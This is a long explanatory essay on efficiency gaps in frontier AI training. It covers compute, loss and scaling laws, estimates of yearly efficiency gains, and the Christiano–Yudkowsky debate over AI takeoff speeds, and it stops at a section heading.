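# Why competition may or may not quickly close efficiency gaps in frontier AI training

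## What counts as an efficiency gap in AI training

An efficiency gap in AI training is the difference between the efficiency a company achieves when it trains a model and the efficiency it could achieve with a better method. These gaps matter most to frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, because they spend so much on computing. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to the research group Epoch AI. Saving one per cent of that would be worth about $500 million.

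One view, based on such figures, is that competing labs would find and adopt any large shortcut almost at once, so few can remain unused. The opposing view is that real gains go unused for months or years because of testing, scarce engineering time, hardware supply, risk and weak private rewards. To judge between them, it helps to know how labs train models, what an efficiency gain is, and what a lab might be missing.

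### Training, compute and loss

Compute is the amount of calculation that a training run uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The notation 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP to train GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Training newer models doesn't always take far more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP each, and many took much less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

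Training starts with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts it to give more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

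Loss is the average error of those predictions on held-out text, which the developer kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token in the text. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives 0, so lower loss is better. Log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are other names for the same quantity.

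After pretraining, the model attempts tasks, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Loss is also a poor tool for comparing companies because it changes with the test data and with how a developer cuts text into tokens, as the blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A lab can therefore track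 its own efficiency much more easily than an outsider can compare it with a rival's.

Before the final run that produces a released model, a company trains many other models to test ideas, generates artificial training data, and trains some models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. They put the share at 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

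Experiment compute, which a lab uses to try ideas, thus appears to cost much more than the final run. On these figures, a method that only halved the cost of OpenAI's final runs would have saved about $240 million in 2024, or 5% of the research and development total. A method that also made experiments cheaper would have saved more. Better training methods often do both, because many experiments are themselves small training runs.

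### Measuring a gain

The compute-efficiency gain from an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If a lab needs 1e25 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 5e24, the gain is 2x. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function f(C), so the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. This allows for scale-dependent improvements, whose gain changes with the size of the training run.

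Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain over a reference method. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). If the lab in the example keeps its budget of 1e25 FLOP and adopts the new method, its effective compute is 2e25 FLOP, and its model will be as good as one trained with the old method on twice the compute. The lab can use the gain to train an equally good model with less compute, a better model with the same compute, or a slightly better model with slightly less compute.

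*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that any figure for effective compute depends on the choice of performance measure, so a method could be a 2x gain when measured by loss and a quite different gain on a programming test. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adds that progress may make existing capabilities cheaper faster than it makes new ones possible, and a single number for effective compute does not separate the two effects.

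Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab whose largest model took 1e25 FLOP to train can distil it into a model of similar ability that needs much less compute, which counts as a large compute-efficiency gain. But as Epoch AI notes, distillation does not let that lab use another 1e25 FLOP to train a more capable model than it already had.

A lab can't calculate its total efficiency gain by multiplying the gains from individual improvements. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements on small models, first one at a time and then in combination. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the combined gain was 7.9x. A lab with ten untried ideas, each worth 1.2x by itself, should therefore not expect the full 6x that comes from multiplying them.

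### From compute to quality

Loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute, a regularity that Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts among the most important empirical findings in the field. The basic form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation, is

L = E + A·C^(-α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute a lab used, because no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The term A·C^(-α) is the reducible part of the loss. The positive constant A sets its scale, and the positive exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

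The formula is fitted to data, and its constants vary between experimental settings, but it can still be accurate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of this shape to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.05. Doubling effective compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(-0.05), or about 0.966, which is a reduction of about 3.4%. To halve the reducible loss, a lab would need 2^20 times as much effective compute, or about a million times as much.

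Published exponents vary, partly because researchers treat the floor differently. The survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules* includes values near 0.05 from fits without a floor, and a value of 0.154 from a fit with a floor of 1.69. With the larger exponent, a 2x gain lowers the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by about 10%. If the total loss were 2.0, the reducible part would be 0.31, and the 2x gain would lower the total to about 1.97. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that the floor is unknown for frontier models, and that Pachocki concedes this is a weakness of loss as a measure.

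A method that halves the cost of training may change the loss by only 1% or 2% if the lab uses the savings to train a better model. Changes in the loss of real models are of a similar size. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of successive OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.022 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rose by about 2%. A lab without a method that halves training costs will not necessarily look worse to its customers, because it can make up the difference with a larger budget or more reinforcement learning.

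### Where gains come from

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money with a formula that also serves to sort the sources of gains:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 1e25 FLOP on H800s takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Halving the FLOP, doubling the utilisation, or using a chip that is twice as fast for the same hourly price would each save about $11 million.

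Better algorithms reduce the FLOP a lab needs. They include new network designs, such as the Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM in language models, and better procedures for adjusting the model during training.

Better data also reduces the FLOP needed. In 2019 a typical public collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained separate models to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared data and algorithms in small training runs and found that data had contributed more. They add that this comparison understates the value of algorithmic work, much of which makes more compute usable by keeping very large runs from breaking down.

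Better software can raise chip utilisation without changing the amount of useful calculation. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises a central calculation of the Transformer so that chips spend less time moving data to and from memory. The remaining source of efficiency is the chips themselves, which can have a higher peak speed or a lower price. OpenAI pursues both routes, and *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes software that makes hardware more productive and hardware designed for the company's own workloads.

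Strictly speaking, only algorithms and data produce compute-efficiency gains, while software and chips make each FLOP cheaper. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes the same distinction in the scaling relation, where C is the number of calculations, regardless of the machine that performs them. A faster chip leaves E, A and α unchanged but lets the lab afford a larger C. A lab can have either kind of efficiency gap, and a claim that "training could be ten times cheaper" may refer to either.

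### Three gaps that the debate confuses

A lab may train less efficiently than is possible because nobody has found a better method, because it knows of one but does not use it, or because a rival has one that it lacks. Competition can close the first kind of gap through research, the second through adoption and the third through copying, and there is no reason to expect all three to happen at the same speed.

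Scaling laws provide a good example of an undiscovered method. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training data, but it put too little into data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the earlier error to small test models, a failure to count some of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and an unsuitable setting for the start of training. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute penalty for following the older rule grows with the size of the run, though it stays below 10x over much of the range in current use. They caution that it is unclear which rule many developers followed.

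Any lab that followed the 2020 rule was wasting compute without knowing it. Competition can shrink a gap like this only by pushing labs to fund more research, and the labs cannot tell how large the gap is while it lasts.

A lab can also know about a method and choose not to use it. In 2025 OpenAI could in principle have applied much more reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5, its largest model, but it built GPT-5 on a smaller model instead. Epoch AI attributes the choice to a shortage of time, because scaling up reinforcement learning takes a lot of testing and good data, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals whose models were already better at programming. Competition normally speeds adoption by giving a lab reason to spend staff time and experiment compute on a promising method, but in this case it also left less time to do so. Adoption is limited partly by engineering bandwidth, the number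 of changes a lab's staff can build, debug and combine in a given time.

A backlog of this kind may explain the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. In a LessWrong comment, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) suggests that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research all at once, after failing for a long time to scale up pretraining. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but does not insist on it. The loss figures alone cannot show whether it is correct, because a burst of new discoveries would produce much the same curve.

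Gaps between labs arise when one company has a method that its rivals lack. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, using about 50 times fewer FLOP. The comparison covers only models with public weights, so Magic could be ahead of, level with or behind the closed frontier labs.

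Copying and independent rediscovery both close this sort of gap. Denain and Wu list several routes: publications and rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, studying its behaviour for clues to how its developer built it, and simply knowing that something is possible. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge reaches competitors who did not pay for the research.

The company with the most efficient methods doesn't necessarily have the most capable models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies that far behind in compute have a strong incentive to use it more efficiently.

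## The case that competition closes gaps quickly

A company that spends billions of dollars on compute has an obvious reason to look for ways to spend less. The argument that large efficiency gaps close quickly starts from that incentive:

1. A large efficiency gain is worth much more to a frontier lab than it costs to find.
2. Many able people at several labs are therefore looking for such gains.
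3. Once one lab adopts a gain, its rivals must match it or fall behind.
4. Large gains therefore do not stay unused for long.

But labs can overlook a valuable efficiency gain because it doesn't look promising, and a hundred researchers can all explore the same ideas. A lab that adopts the gain may also grow too slowly to threaten its competitors.

### What a large gain is worth

Suppose a lab plans a training run that will cost $1 billion. A method with a compute-efficiency gain of g would reach the same result for $1 billion ÷ g, which saves $1 billion × (1 − 1/g). A 2x gain would save $500 million. Suppose also that finding and testing the method takes 20 people one year, at $1.5 million each, plus $20 million of experiment compute. The project costs $50 million, so it is worth funding if its chance of success is above 10%.

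| Gain | Saving on a $1 billion run | Chance of success at which a $50 million project breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02x | $20 million | none: it loses money even if it succeeds |
| 1.1x | $91 million | 55% |
| 1.5x | $333 million | 15% |
| 2x | $500 million | 10% |
| 10x | $900 million | 6% |

On these hypothetical figures, a lab should fund projects with a small chance of a large gain and ignore small gains unless they are cheap to find. But 35 gains of 1.02x would multiply to 2x if they combined perfectly, which gains rarely do. A lab could therefore have a large gap made up of gains each too small to justify a project. The argument gives little reason to expect that kind of gap to close.

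The saving only roughly measures the method's value. It understates the value if the method also makes later runs and experiments cheaper, and overstates it if rivals soon copy the method. A $1 billion run is also large by the standards of 2024, when Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final runs together cost about $480 million. The calculation also assumes that a lab can hire 20 more suitable people, but the lab may have to take them off other work.

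### The dispute over AI takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the best-known source of the argument. In it, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that AI's transformation of the world, which people in the field call takeoff, would be gradual rather than sudden. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will usually build that version first.

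The essay also argues that competition for profits should produce intermediate systems before anyone trains an AI capable of taking over the world. If a company could raise the money to train such an AI, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train a weaker but still revolutionary system. The same reasoning suggests that a lab will rarely find a tenfold gain in training efficiency in one step, because somebody would already have profited from the smaller gains leading up to it.

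Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this picture of investment was unrealistic. In September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on the essay and then argued with Christiano in an online chat, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He described an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about a trick such as batch normalisation, which makes a neural network easier to train by rescaling the signals inside it. Christiano expected this to happen all the time to individual projects, but not at the state of the art, where developers "have picked the low hanging fruit".

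Christiano gave the general rule in a later conversation with Yudkowsky that November. He said that giant jumps are surprising when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, and that many people will generally be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. Together these claims come close to the numbered argument above, although Christiano offered them only as descriptions of what typically happens.

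*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten summarizing the dispute, illustrates the rule with a company that has no sales department. When the chief executive notices and hires salespeople, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. Such a jump is possible only because the chief executive ignored profit for years. AI companies care about profit, so in Christiano's view they will already have made any "trivial change that can make their product 10x better".

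Christiano's position was more moderate than the numbered argument. Yudkowsky asked whether it allowed for a clever trick that halved the training time of a translation system. Christiano said it did, and that a 2x reduction was "currently par for the course" when some people at Google had thought about network designs for a while. Christiano expected such improvements to become smaller eventually, but not by 2024. By that standard, a 2x gap at a frontier lab is ordinary, and only a much larger gap would count against Christiano's view.

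On this view, competition is also a matter of degree. Christiano said that language modelling in 2021 was not very competitive, because it was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. Spending has grown enormously since then, so by the same reasoning large gains should be harder to find now, though still possible. In the comments on the November transcript, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

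### Ideas that do not look valuable

People can compete for a valuable idea only if they can tell that it is valuable. Yudkowsky made this point in November with an analogy from evolution. In it, an investor wants to breed faster cheetahs and can copy any other species. For most of history the investor would study falcons and ignore humans, because a little general intelligence does not make an animal run faster. Humans need a great deal of intelligence before they can build cars, and by then cheetahs can no longer compete. A decisive line of research could look just as unpromising to investors until very late.

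Christiano answered that the analogy compared the wrong abilities. He thought the important question was when AI becomes useful for designing better robots, not when it becomes a better robot itself. Even a system that was mediocre at research would be very valuable, so it would attract investment long before it became decisive. A commenter on the transcript similarly argued that new technologies, such as solar power and digital computers, usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that in important fields people notice and invest well before the new technology overtakes the old.

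Christiano's answer works less well for training methods. A mediocre research assistant is still useful, but a training method may give no gain until it is used at large scale. A lab running small experiments then has no reason to invest in the method unless it has a theoretical reason to expect the gain. The answer is stronger for methods that give a modest gain early and a larger one later.

Yudkowsky also cited the historical cases of Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Yudkowsky and Christiano, a year before Bitcoin appeared, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transaction volume. In AlphaGo's case, other companies were investing billions of dollars in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's specialised chips was trying to build a similar system. Yudkowsky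 concluded that advances very often come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

Christiano thought that AlphaGo confirmed the rule. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky a few days later, Christiano said that DeepMind could make so much progress because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". Christiano also estimated how much progress had been available but not pursued. Go programs had been improving by roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's later system AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate, so it was about 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences, Christiano settled on about ten years, up from five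 at the start of the discussion.

In a neglected field, one rich company can therefore make about a decade of progress in a few years. Frontier training is heavily funded, but another commenter on the November transcript objected that the rule depends on how one defines the field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight more broadly, including balloons and airships. Similarly, many people work on pretraining, but a particular unusual approach to it might have only two people working on it worldwide.

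Counting researchers can also exaggerate how widely they search. Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worked on machine translation in 2021, and that most of them were applying existing techniques to new languages or making small changes that beat the previous record by 1.2%, enough for a publication. Yudkowsky gave no data, but the incentive is plausible. A researcher whose career depends on regular small successes has reason to avoid an idea that will probably fail, even if it would be worth a great deal on average.

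Their discussion of EfficientZero is the most useful case for judging the dispute, because it concerns an efficiency gain at a leading lab. EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from much less experience than DeepMind's MuZero. Yudkowsky at first presented it as a refutation of Christiano's view, because he believed the gain was one or two orders of magnitude. The writer Gwern then estimated it at about 4x, and Yudkowsky agreed that 4x over two years was standard for software and did not contradict Christiano's view. DeepMind also published a very similar method almost immediately afterwards, so it had not fallen behind, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

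The same case is weaker evidence that labs quickly adopt whatever works. Part of EfficientZero's improvement came from training the system to predict its own internal description of the next video frame. Beth Barnes, another participant, called this "a super obvious thing to do", remembered people discussing it in about 2018, and asked a friend at DeepMind why the lab had not done it. The friend said DeepMind had tried it, but before the lab was focusing on learning from little data. The method had not helped with the lab's goals at the time, so DeepMind seems to have ignored it for a while.

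Two forecasts from these exchanges can now be checked. In September 2021 Christiano thought that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about a tenfold markup and expected competitors to reduce it over the coming years. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to about 75% in 2025. Strong competitors and very large profits did not close that gap in four years, although it was a gap in prices, not training methods.

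The other forecast was about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%, after first saying 4%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence from a single question. It also fits one part of Christiano's view, since two of the richest labs reached the same level within days of each other and no small outsider surprised them.

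### "If it worked, someone would be using it"

People often use the argument in reverse to judge a particular idea. They reason that if a new training method were really twice as efficient, some lab would already be using it. The LessWrong writer johnswentworth calls the general form of this reasoning the generalised efficient markets principle. It holds that anything that would bring a large windfall of money or status will not be easy, because otherwise someone would already have taken it, just as someone would already have picked up a $100 bill from the floor of Grand Central Station at rush hour.

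The principle has an exception for people who are the best in the world at a relevant skill, since they may see an opportunity that nobody else can. In AI training, the principle is therefore a good reason for an amateur to doubt a simple idea for halving training costs, but a much weaker one for a specialist at a frontier lab.

How much anyone should learn from the absence of adoption depends on how the labs search. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working. There are five labs, and each would by now have adopted a working idea with probability 40%. No lab adopts an idea that does not work. If the labs search independently, the chance that all five would miss a working idea is

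0.6^5 ≈ 0.078

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the idea works, given that nobody has adopted it, is then

(0.10 × 0.078) ÷ (0.10 × 0.078 + 0.90) ≈ 0.9%

So the absence of adoption is strong evidence against the idea. But now suppose that the labs all think alike, so that either all five adopt a working idea or none does. The chance that they miss it is simply 0.6, and the calculation becomes

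(0.10 × 0.6) ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90) ≈ 6%

In this case five labs, or even fifty, would provide no more evidence than one. Real labs are somewhere in between. They compete, and their managers have different tastes, but they hire from the same small group of people, read the same papers and use similar tests to choose between ideas.

Labs also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether an idea is unused. Suppose outsiders would learn of only one adoption in four. Each lab would then have a 10% chance of visibly adopting a working idea. Even if the five labs searched independently, the chance that outsiders would see no adoption would be 0.9^5, or 59%.

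| How the labs search | Adoptions that outsiders see | Chance of seeing none if the idea works | Revised chance that the idea works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | All | 8% | 0.9% |
| Independently | One in four | 59% | 6% |
| All alike | All | 60% | 6% |
| All alike | One in four | 69% | 7% |

An outsider who began at 10% should therefore drop only to about 6% or 7% if either problem is present. The 40% chance that a working idea is adopted is also an assumption. The chance might be 10% for an idea that appeared last month or would take a lot of scarce engineering time. The outsider would then again end up at about 6%, even with independent search and full visibility.

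An idea can also be worth testing even if it will probably fail. On the $1 billion run, an idea for a 2x gain with a 6% chance of working is worth about $30 million before costs. Even at 0.9% it is worth more than $4 million, which could pay for a small experiment. If every lab assumed that unused ideas were bad, none would test them, and the fact that an idea was unused would no longer be evidence against it.

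### Share prices and production methods

Economists have studied this problem in financial markets. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) considers traders who can pay to learn more about what an asset is worth. If the price already reflected everything the informed traders knew, everyone else could learn it free by looking at the price, and nobody would pay for information. But then the price would contain no such information, and buying some would be profitable. In equilibrium, prices must be wrong by just enough to repay the informed traders for what they spend on information.

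Likewise, competition among labs can reduce the expected profit from further search to the cost of searching, but it cannot eliminate the gains that make search worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $50 million project with a 10% chance of success breaks even if success would bring a 2x gain. A sensible lab would therefore pass up some possible 2x gains that are this expensive and uncertain. The more research costs, the larger the gains that can remain unused even under intense competition.

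Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how well financial markets work. In the September conversation that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky said he had read about the troubled Chinese property company Evergrande several weeks before related shares fell sharply. He asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if markets with so many traders and such low barriers to entry can react late. Christiano pointed out that the overall market had fallen only 1.5% over a long weekend, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% move was close to noise, but he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande.

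By November, Yudkowsky was describing markets as "almost entirely efficient", in the sense that even when prices are wrong, a trader can make only a tiny fraction of what someone who knew future prices could. A stock market can therefore be very hard to beat and still have large pricing errors. Frontier training could be similar, in that researchers might find it very hard to identify the next large gain, even though it will look obvious in ten years.

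Corrections also spread differently in markets and in AI training. A trader who discovers that a share is underpriced can buy it until the price rises, and the new price then applies to everyone, including traders who did nothing and don't know why it rose. A lab that discovers a better training method changes only its own training. Each rival has to learn about the method, be convinced that it works, and adapt it to its own software and data. A trader can buy in seconds and usually reverse the trade, whereas adopting a new training method can take months and may spoil an expensive run.

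It is also hard to profit from a rival's inefficiency the way a trader can profit by betting against an overpriced share. A more efficient lab has to win customers from its rivals with a better or cheaper product, which works only if customers notice and the lab has enough capacity to serve them. The third step of the argument, in which one adopter forces the rest to follow, describes this slower process.

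A well-known experiment shows how badly the process can work. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) studied 17 textile firms near Mumbai, with an average of about 270 employees. Eleven firms, chosen at random, received five months of free help from a consulting company, while the other six received only a one-month diagnosis of their problems. The consultants recommended 38 standard practices, such as recording quality defects, servicing machines regularly and keeping track of stock.

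The plants that received the full treatment increased their use of these practices by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the control plants. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that annual profits rose by more than $300,000. The practices were neither new nor secret. The researchers concluded that owners had failed to adopt them mainly because they lacked information. Owners had not heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable.

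Competition had not forced the owners to learn, because efficient firms could not easily take business from inefficient ones. Tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and new firms struggled to raise money. Owners were also reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so a firm's growth was limited by the number of male relatives who could run its plants. Frontier labs are much better informed than these firms and can raise money far more easily. The experiment covers only 17 firms in one industry, so it cannot show how common such gaps are. But it shows that a profitable method can remain unused for years when firms that adopt it have trouble expanding, and a lab that cannot get enough chips may have the same trouble.

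Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied a case in which incentives worked much better. Hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines of maize, typically raised yields by 15% to 20%. Griliches described its spread through each part of the United States with a logistic curve:

P(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^-(a + bt))

P is the share of maize land planted with hybrids at time t, K is the share at which it levels off, a sets when the spread begins, and b sets its speed. Adoption takes about 4.4 ÷ b years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. In Iowa b was about 1, so this took a little over four years. In much of the South, adoption began later and went more slowly.

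Profit explained much of the difference. Farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to the value of each acre, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most. This supports the argument's central claim that larger rewards lead to faster adoption. But even in Iowa, where hybrids were on sale and clearly profitable, farmers took about four years to make most of the switch. Breeders also had to develop new hybrids for each region's climate and soil, much as a lab may have to adapt a rival's method to its own system.

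A frontier lab stands to gain far more from a better training method than a farmer did from hybrid seed, and only a handful of labs have to switch, so adoption could be considerably faster. But a small training run is a much less reliable guide to a large one than a few acres of hybrid seed were to the rest of the farm.

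## How fast efficiency has improved and how long ideas have waited

Griliches could follow the spread of hybrid maize year by year in farm statistics, but frontier labs publish nothing comparable. Outsiders instead estimate how fast training efficiency improves overall, or compare the date of a method's first paper with the date of the first large model that used it. The overall rates get more attention, but the dates are better evidence of how long gains go unused.

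### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all measured by their loss on the same few collections of text, and fitted a scaling law of the form

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

One way to measure progress is to multiply a model's parameter count and its number of training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a model from 2022 counts as larger than a model of the same size from 2016. On a fit of this kind, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

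In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, guessed that training efficiency was improving at "maybe ~4x/year", up from the 1.68x given in a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. Amodei used the 4x rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of $6 million, was nothing extraordinary. At that rate costs fall fourfold in a year, and Amodei judged V3 to be about 2x behind the leading American models, so a cost one-eighth of theirs would have been on trend. Amodei did not explain how the 4x was derived, and was writing as a competitor of DeepSeek in defence of American export controls.

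Efficiency gains can also be estimated from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given score on standard tests fell by 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at models with public weights, which any company can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. This rate is for running models, and training efficiency may improve at a different speed.

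Comparing the training compute of models with similar benchmark scores gives much higher figures. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They used families of models trained at several sizes to estimate how much the score rises with compute, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better software. This gave an estimate of 6x a year, and a different statistical method gave 20x. Directly comparing models with similar scores gave results from 2x to 400x, with a median near 10x, but they called this method unreliable.

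The researcher Aaron Scher nevertheless compared models directly. For each level of a benchmark index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. According to Epoch AI's review of the literature, the median efficiency gain across levels was 16x a year, and Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

| Source | Period | Held constant | What falls | Gain per year |
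|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss on fixed text | Pretraining compute | About 3x |
| Amodei | Around 2025 | General quality | Training cost | About 4x, a guess |
| *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | Benchmark score | Cost of running the model, net of chip prices | About 3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | To 2025 | Combined capability score | Training compute | 6x or 20x |
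| Scher | 2023–2025 | Benchmark index | Lowest training compute so far | 16x |

Two attempts to combine such figures produced very different estimates. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led two of the studies in the table, estimated about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and warned that his guess might change for trivial reasons. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, giving the most weight to the fall in running costs, and estimated about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x.

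### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figure measures catch-up, which is how little training compute someone needs to match a capability that already exists. A developer who is catching up can distil existing models, train on text those models generated and target well-known benchmarks. They can also let the new model reason for longer when it answers, which raises its score without adding training compute. Much of this does little to help a frontier lab train a better model than any it already has. The older estimate instead understates progress, because it relies on loss on a fixed text, which doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

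In a direct comparison, a difference between companies can also look like progress over time. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around 5x less training compute. Extrapolating from those two points implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year, which nobody achieved. If the compute estimates are right, the two companies trained with very different efficiency in the same summer, and competition is supposed to close gaps like that. But both estimates come from outsiders, and xAI may have used its extra compute to give Grok 4 other abilities.

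Nearly every method also has trouble separating software gains from compute gains, because the two grew together. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a statistical fit may therefore credit software with gains that rising compute produced or made possible. The 2024 fit also assumes that all labs have equally good software at any one time. Epoch AI cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

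A lab could avoid most of these problems by training a large model with its methods from two years ago and comparing it with its current model. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that accurate estimates could require training extra systems that the company would never use in a product. Labs have little commercial reason to pay for that, so the public figures remain rough. Most of these figures also predate 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster than before.

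### How much of the total is new algorithms

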